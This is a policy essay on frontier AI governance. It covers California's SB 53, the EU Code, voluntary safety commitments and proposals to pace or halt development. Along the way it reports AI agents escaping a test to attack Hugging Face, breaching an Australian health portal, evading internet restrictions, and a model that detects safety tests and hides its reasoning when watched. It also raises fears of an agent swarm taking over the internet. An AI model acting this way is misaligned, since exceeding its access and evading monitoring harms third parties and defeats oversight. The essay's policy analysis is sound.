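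The companies' main frameworks have changed less. Of the twelve companies METR compared, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation among their threats by December 2025. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though the Code requires it to assess that risk, and it leaves the statutory definitions to separate documents. The laws seem to be producing fairly similar compliance documents, but the main frameworks still differ.

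This split may weaken enforcement. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", so a cautious lawyer would put only easily kept promises in that document and leave the ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to the voluntary policy, but it is harder to prove that a statement misled people than that a company skipped a test it had promised.

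Vague wording offers companies similar protection. xAI's framework, for example, referred to thresholds that the company "may utilize", and a promise worded that way is hard to break. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced several firm promises with plans and recommendations. It gave other reasons, chiefly its rivals' conduct, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. But SB 53 did not prevent the change either, since it only required Anthropic to publish the new text and justify it.

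The Code leaves less room for this because it requires tiers to be measurable. Microsoft, which signed the Code, deliberately uses qualitative thresholds such as "meaningful uplift". The AI Office could reasonably ask how Microsoft would measure that. If the office accepted a general description, the requirement would mean very little, so its effect depends largely on how strictly the office interprets "measurable".

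Even a strict reading would not make the thresholds equal. Larkspur's doubling and Pennant's tripling both refer to a capability and give a number, so either scale would have the form the Code requires if it had one more tier above the result for L3. But the AI Office can ask Pennant why it considers the risk below a tripling acceptable, and the Commission can act under the Act if the answer is poor. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could also be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

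SB 53 could become more effective if the industry agreed on its own standards. The law requires every framework to describe how the company incorporates industry-consensus best practices, so it would be hard for a company not to address a published rule on, for example, how long a filter must withstand a hired team's attempts to break it. A company that wrote the rule into its framework would then face a fine for ignoring it, though one that didn't want the rule could still describe its approach in a sentence or two without committing to anything.

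### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent information requests that month. It can also evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined anyone under these provisions.

In the main American case, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are general laws that long predate frontier AI. The press accounts do not describe a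 claim under SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law can also apply to a business that has broken another statute.

Bonta has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides only a fine when a company violates its framework. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. He would need 400 violations to match a single maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53, but a court may count thousands of violations of a consumer law.

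It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. No deaths or injuries are known, so the most likely reason it had to report would be that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. The agents escaped during a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies.

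OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, and that he accuses the company of providing little more than public material and redacted messages in response. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

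SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will combine the figures and leave out the companies' names, but they should give some idea of how many incidents developers thought the law required them to report.

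## Do voluntary commitments or statutes manage frontier risk better?

Voluntary commitments led most of the leading AI companies to write safety frameworks before any legislature required them. They have worked worst when they were expensive to keep or hard for outsiders to check. Statutes can correct some of this, but only if they define the duty clearly and make ignoring it more expensive than complying.

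### What companies did with their promises

The pledge from the Seoul summit in May 2024 is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR listed six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI of China, Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones.

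Twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, which is a better result than it sounds because the twelve include most of the Western companies near the frontier. The deadline probably helped, since over half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But publishing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Stelling and colleagues add that vague wording makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

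*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an older set of promises in more detail. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if they found public evidence that it had kept the promise. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

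The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage of the study gives 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores are consistent with 17.) These scores probably understate the companies' security. Companies have good reason not to publish details that could help thieves, most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more.

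The companies did best on the commitments that suited them commercially. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Nobody was responsible for monitoring the commitments, so a company that did nothing faced only some bad publicity two years later.

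The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the newest broad scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They could choose how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework two years after they promised one.

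These grades measure how good the experts think a company's practices are, not whether it kept its commitments. The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify the companies' claims. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this information. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for a policy opinion.

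The index also doesn't measure purely voluntary conduct, since California's law and the European rules already applied to some of the companies. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. That is some evidence that statutes work, although the institute found that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

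### How the companies behaved in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without a law requiring them to. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to "Path to Astra". Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts". In late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

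These pauses are the best evidence for the voluntary approach. The companies gave up time in a close race, and a regulator would probably have needed weeks to gather the facts before ordering anything similar. But OpenAI paused after its agents had already attacked another company, and it alone decided when it was safe to resume. Legal pressure may also have played a part. By the end of September, the FTC and California's Attorney General were both investigating, so continuing would have been legally risky.

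Companies have also weakened their voluntary commitments. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, although in August it was willing to stop some work. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges. One of its reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

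Anthropic can reply that it replaced a promise it might have broken with one it can keep. That may be more honest, but it doesn't help people who had relied on the first promise, and they couldn't vote on the change or challenge it in court.

OpenAI's conduct towards Australia is harder to defend. In June, one of its agents was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test when it got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, reports that OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing a public inbox.

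OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government also failed to detect the breach, and that its own investigation will examine this failure. But a short warning in August would have let the government start investigating and fixing the breach. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

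A statute would not necessarily have done better. California's law probably didn't cover the incident, because nobody was hurt. If it had, the 15-day deadline for reporting would have run out on 27 August, and the report would have gone to an office in California. A legal duty would have helped Australia only if it had covered break-ins without injuries and required OpenAI to tell the victim.

### Two older industries

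Companies in the chemical and nuclear industries also tried to regulate themselves after disasters. American chemical manufacturers set up the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt codes of conduct on pollution, safety and contact with local communities. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that didn't.

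*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that industries find it hard to regulate themselves effectively without explicit sanctions. Membership may even have protected some polluters by letting them look responsible without changing much.

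Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own factory, whereas its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, AI companies should be fairly good at preventing failures that hurt their own business, such as the theft of a valuable model, but worse at preventing harm to other people.

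The nuclear industry had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees found that INPO had greatly improved safety, mainly through pressure from other operators, who believed that one more serious accident anywhere could shut them all down. He also found that this pressure depended on backing from the federal regulator.

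At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the owner acted on INPO's criticism only after the government stepped in. INPO knew the plant better than the government did and had criticised it for years, but the owner had done little in response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the company's management, and its top executives left.

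A disaster at one AI lab could bring harsh regulation for all of them, just as an accident at one nuclear plant could for all nuclear operators. But most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to each other and close a plant for repairs without losing its market. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers, so even INPO's methods would probably work less well for them.

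### The case for voluntary rules

A company can change its own rules quickly. Anthropic amended its rewritten policy four times between February and July 2026, while the audits in the Illinois law signed that July do not begin until 2028. Speed matters when a test can become useless within a year. But a company can remove a safeguard as quickly as it adds one, and a legislature can get some of the same speed by writing the general duty into law and letting an agency revise the details.

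The companies also know more about their models than anyone else does. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, and it therefore favours independent assessment. This is a good argument against detailed rules written by politicians, but a weaker one against having a regulator at all, because governments can hire experts. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that Britain's AI institute is far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, so the American government's lack of expertise is partly a choice about budgets. He also points out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes, though both know their products better than the government does.

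Uncertain science is a stronger reason for caution about legislating. Nobody knows how much biological uplift makes a model too dangerous, and Congress would probably choose badly if it had to set a threshold in a statute today. But many useful duties don't require a threshold. Australia wanted to know that another company's agent had opened its files, even though the science of AI risk was unsettled. Duties to guard model weights and report test results truthfully don't depend on settled science either.

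Rules also burden small companies more, because a large lab can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies this argument to the White House Accord. If Congress later turned the Accord's measures into law, the signatories would have written rules that they already meet and their smaller rivals don't. This concern is fair, but it applies to voluntary rules as much as to statutes. A statute can at least exempt small companies openly, as the three state laws largely do.

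Finally, a bad law may be hard to repeal. Hyperdimensional's 2025 proposal, *Be It Enacted*, would regulate very little to avoid this problem. Large developers would have to disclose how they test for severe risks and how they intend their models to behave. States could not pass certain kinds of AI laws for three years. Anyone harmed by a model could still sue under existing negligence and product liability law.

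This would improve on a purely voluntary system, because the public would know what each company was doing. But courts mostly award money after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Three years is also a long time in this field, about as long as safety frameworks have existed. Congress could reduce the danger of a bad law more directly by giving the law an expiry date.

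### The case for statutes

A voluntary system lets companies benefit from other companies' caution without contributing to it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul pledge, and eight of the companies that signed failed to publish a framework. If one careless lab causes a disaster, the careful ones suffer too, so each has a reason to want rules for all. A US law could not fully solve this, since a Chinese lab with no business in America can ignore it. But it could bind every lab that sells in America, which covers most of the competition that American companies complain about.

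A safeguard can also be well worth its price to society but not to the company paying for it. Suppose a safeguard would cost Larkspur $200 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year. But if Larkspur is worth $10 billion, that is the most it can lose in a disaster. The safeguard would then save the company an average of only $100 million a year, so Larkspur would make more money without it. If Pennant also skips the safeguard and cuts its prices, competition gives Larkspur even less reason to pay for it.

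A fine changes this calculation only if it is large enough and likely enough. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation makes almost no difference to a company that saves $100 million by breaking the rule. A fine of $300 million, which European law allows for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, would make the safeguard worthwhile if Larkspur thought its chance of being caught was more than about one in three. A legislature therefore has to fund inspectors as well as write penalties, because a large fine that companies don't expect to pay is little more effective than a voluntary commitment.

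The FTC can already act against a company that deceives its customers, without a new statute. Londono's market-oriented case for the Accord relies on this power to enforce the promises that companies make in public. But the FTC can enforce only promises that are clear enough to break. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the Accord's signatories merely "believe" each company "should" have the controls. A company that wants to avoid FTC enforcement can word its promises this way.

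Statutes also give the public a say in risks that it will bear. When Anthropic changed its policy, nobody outside the company had to agree. Voters elected President Trump, who prefers voluntary rules, and a Congress that has so far passed nothing stricter, but they also elected the legislators in California, New York and Illinois who did. They can remove a politician who makes the wrong decision, but not the head of an AI company.

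But a law can be almost as weak as a pledge if, like SB 53, it lets each company choose its own thresholds. The useful comparison is between a particular law and the voluntary system it would replace.

### Who wants what

The Trump administration has mostly chosen voluntary rules. It cancelled an earlier requirement that developers share their safety test results with the federal government, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Trump said the companies that signed the Accord were "really going to be policing each other". Many founders and investors agree with him. KSL describes a San Francisco event where they praised the hands-off approach as good for profits.

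The largest labs have asked for more regulation than the administration wants. In September, OpenAI backed the independent audit requirements in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with access similar to employees'. Elon Musk wants the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. Meta, by contrast, prefers each company to remain responsible for its own products.

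A lab that asks for regulation may want to burden its smaller rivals, or to replace fifty state laws with one weak federal law. But a careful lab would also ask for regulation, because a law would stop its competitors from undercutting it. Continued support for a bill once it contains penalties and an assessor that the lab doesn't control is a better sign of the lab's motives.

Some of the people who most doubt voluntary commitments have worked on them. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised at the time that the pledges would not be enough. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's thresholds to be measurable and enforceable from outside the company, and wants Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause.

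### Combining the two

Few of these proposals are purely voluntary or purely statutory. In most of them, the law sets a duty and someone else writes the details. For example, a statute could require Larkspur to have filters that withstand a determined attack. A separate standard could then require that a hired team try for four weeks to break them and fail. If attackers improved, whoever maintains the standard could extend the test to eight weeks without waiting for Congress.

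| Arrangement | What the law fixes | Who writes the detail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework (California's SB 53) | A duty to publish a framework and follow it | Each company | A company can set itself easy rules |
| Supervised industry body (FINRA, for US brokers) | Compulsory membership and a government agency above the body | The industry body | Large members may favour themselves |
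| Code of practice (European Union) | General duties to assess and reduce risk | Independent experts | Much depends on how the regulator reads the code |
| Licensed assessors (the FRONTIER Act bill) | A duty to undergo assessment | Private bodies with a government licence | Assessors may go easy on the companies that pay them |
| Negotiated agreement (foreign investment in the US) | The government's power to impose conditions | Officials and the company together | Companies may get different terms |

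The last of these is less familiar in debates about AI. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks, and can impose conditions on companies. An article in Homeland Security News Wire by a former negotiator for the committee explains that the law requires these conditions to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A similar body for AI could tailor its conditions to labs with very different models and customers. The conditions would be less consistent across labs, unless the body published them and treated similar cases alike.

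All these arrangements rely on somebody checking the companies, and private checkers have failed before. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that finance and aviation had shown the limits of third-party assessment "time and again". The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later blamed Boeing for concealing information and the agency for weak oversight.

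A public agency can therefore leave the detailed work to others only if it has enough skilled staff to notice their mistakes. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious candidate in the United States, but Sanger calls it a "bit player" in the current debates. Even a well-designed hybrid law could achieve little if the agency in charge remained that small.

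## How does pacing AI development differ from stopping it?

*Pacing* AI development means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance while development continues. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for this and his main rivals said they agreed, though a regulator too small to check one company's tests would find it even harder to control the speed of a whole industry. Other people want the most dangerous kinds of development to stop. News reports often call both proposals a "pause" or a "slowdown", and use the same words when a company releases a model a few weeks late.

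### Five measures

Suppose Larkspur has finished training L3 and is about to start on its successor, L4. If it delays L3's release, customers have to wait, but its staff can still use L3 to help build L4, so capabilities may advance as fast as before. Elon Musk similarly thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

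A *conditional halt* stops training or release until the company meets a stated safety condition, as in OpenAI's rule for models at its Critical level. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from GovAI, would have other developers also pause related work when one company's model failed a safety test. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

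A company can also pause without a failed test or an earlier promise. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied.

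Under an agreed limit on the rate of progress, Larkspur and Pennant could both keep training, but neither could advance faster than the agreement allowed. A *moratorium* is a general stop to a class of AI development. If L4 belonged to that class, neither developer could train it, however good its safeguards.

| Measure | What it restricts | What triggers it | What ends it | Who could verify it |
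|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Customers' access to one model | Weak safeguards, or caution | The company's decision | Anyone can see that the model isn't on sale, but only insiders see internal use |
| Conditional halt | Training or release of a model | A test result named in the company's framework | The stated safety condition | An auditor who can read the test results |
| Pause by one company | Whatever work the company chooses | The company's judgement | The company's judgement | Staff, or outside evaluators working inside the company |
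| Agreed limit on the rate | How fast all the participants may advance | An agreement or a law, applied to each new model | A decision by the parties or a regulator | Evaluators inside every participating company |
| Moratorium | A class of development, by everyone | A law or treaty | A date, new rules or a stated condition | Inspectors with access to data centres, in every country that takes part |

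### The letter and the two essays

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It does not ask for any of the five. The signatories argue that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people at the leading labs had signed the letter by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

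The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter's signatories disagree among themselves. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims implied in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. Separating these claims makes the disagreement easier to understand, because a person could accept the first two and still doubt that anyone can make an option to slow down work.

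On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that he thought *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors, had drastically sped up progress since the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

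His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows nobody down and is meant to let outsiders check any later limits. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that the first step burdens the company that promises it, which makes the promise credible, while the other two steps also bind its competitors.

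The third step blurs the line between pacing and stopping. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of possible agreement with China. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a "speed limit" on self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Two of his principles concern speed. Under the first, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day wait. Under the second, the agency would set capability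 thresholds and could block a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for the thresholds.

Some legislators also want the labs to slow down together. In September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they doubt that their own laws could.

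### The calls for a stop

In 2023 an open letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* covered the dispute that followed, in which some supposed signatories denied signing. The pause would have ended after six months whether or not safety had improved.

The Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until two conditions are met rather than until a set date. The conditions are "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development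 of superintelligent AI* (2025) described the statement as a call for both a "halt" and a "pause", but the prohibition could last indefinitely. It also covers less than the 2023 letter in one respect, because labs could keep building systems that fall short of superintelligence, though somebody would have to decide which training runs come too close to it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined the two approaches in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Congress could therefore end the pause by enacting such regulations, but it would have to repeal the law to end the ban.

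### How much time each would buy

Suppose leading models now have a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning they complete tasks of that length half the time, and that this horizon doubles every four months. It would reach a working month, about 167 hours, after about 3.4 doublings. That would take 13.5 months with no limit on development, or 27 months if an agreement slowed the doubling to every eight months. If everyone stopped for six months and then continued at the old rate, it would take 19.5 months.

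| | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 45 hours | 128 hours | 362 hours | 13.5 months |
| Doubling every eight months | 27 hours | 45 hours | 76 hours | 27 months |
| Six-month stop, then the old rate | 16 hours | 45 hours | 128 hours | 19.5 months |

After a year, models are equally capable under the stop and the slower rate. They are weaker under the stop before then, and weaker under the slower rate afterwards. Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous therefore has reason to prefer the stop, while someone who fears the models of 2028 gains more from a slower rate that lasts.

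Labs would undo much of the delay by catching up after the six-month stop, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas in the meantime. If the doubling time then fell from four months to three, models would reach 167 hours after about 16 months, so the stop would have delayed them by less than three months. Labs could also catch up after a limit on the rate ended.

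Faster progress also changes the comparison. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, models would make the same gain in under seven months with no limit and under 13 with a six-month stop. A limit that held the doubling time to eight months would still stretch that to 27 months. This depends on the limit working, which can only be checked by measuring progress. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which changed with how it scored cheating, covered a wider range than the entire gain in this example.

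### What the time would be for

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for that time: running the labs more carefully, improving alignment, testing models for longer, and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that society also needs time to harden itself against each new level of ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows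 for safety slowdown* (2026).

Some safety work needs no scientific breakthrough, and Anthropic could do it in months if it had enough people. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Constantin reports that it is moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

Progress on alignment is less predictable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another six months of the same tests would not have settled the question, because the testers needed better methods, and nobody knows how long those will take to invent. This favours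 ending a slowdown when a condition is met rather than on a set date, although the condition might never be met.

Il Foglio questions whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. It suggests that certified containment, fast incident reports and full liability would be less burdensome. That is probably right for the Hugging Face attack alone, but the argument is weaker for automated research, where the worry is that models will become able to escape any containment their developers know how to build.

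Slowing AI development could also delay cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, slower AI means more deaths like that one. Rodriguez replies that a slowdown would leave today's models in use, and that researchers have barely begun to exploit them. Those models could help prevent some of these deaths, but some cures may need a better model.

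### Whether anyone can control the rate

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because chips and data centres are hard to hide. But better methods get more from the same chips, so a fixed cap would allow a little more progress every year. Amodei concedes that limits on such inputs may be "gameable", and prefers capability thresholds. Those thresholds have all the measurement problems labs already face when they test for dangerous abilities.

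A regulator could instead limit training runs. Evaluators inside a company should notice a large run starting, but they would find it harder to judge the many small runs and experiments that improve a model afterwards, or the gains from giving an existing model better tools.

The 60-to-90-day wait is meant to address automated research. It sets a minimum time between generations of models but doesn't limit how much each one improves. If all the other work became almost instant, a 90-day wait would still allow about four generations a year. If each generation brought a doubling, that would be one doubling every three months, which is faster than the rate with no limit in the example above. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". A company might also avoid the wait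 by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last. Most of the slowing would have to come from the thresholds, which don't yet have numbers.

The difficulty is greater between countries. The New Indian Express compares the speed limit with two Cold War precedents, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the later SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as his model. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they could not detect. The SALT agreements capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still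 preferred the idea of pacing to a pause.

Inspectors enforcing a moratorium would need to determine whether a forbidden training run is happening, which is simpler than measuring how fast the industry is improving. They would still need to enter the buildings where AI is trained, so companies would worry about leaks and governments about spies.

Inside the United States, embedded evaluators could do much of this checking if the labs let them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, says the labs have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Payment is another weakness. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and a firm with that much to lose may hesitate to report that its client has broken a limit.

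### Rivals and China

Each lab may keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down together, because a lab that slows down alone loses business to the others. This is the *prisoner's dilemma* in the Axios headline. A US law could not solve this problem for Chinese labs.

How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead and on what the rivals do. Suppose a rival is eight months behind, and the length of the tasks its models can complete keeps doubling every four months. If the leaders stop for six months, their lead falls to two months. If they instead slow to a doubling every eight months, the rival catches up after 16 months, when both can complete 64-hour tasks. These figures apply only if the rival makes its own progress. A rival that mostly copies the leaders, for instance by training on their models' answers, would slow down when they did.

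Amodei wants to protect the lead over China with controls on chip exports, better security for model weights and measures against copying. thezvi thinks he could go further, because the lead is large and China might not advance the frontier much if it caught up. The controls could allow time for a slowdown, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb the country's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

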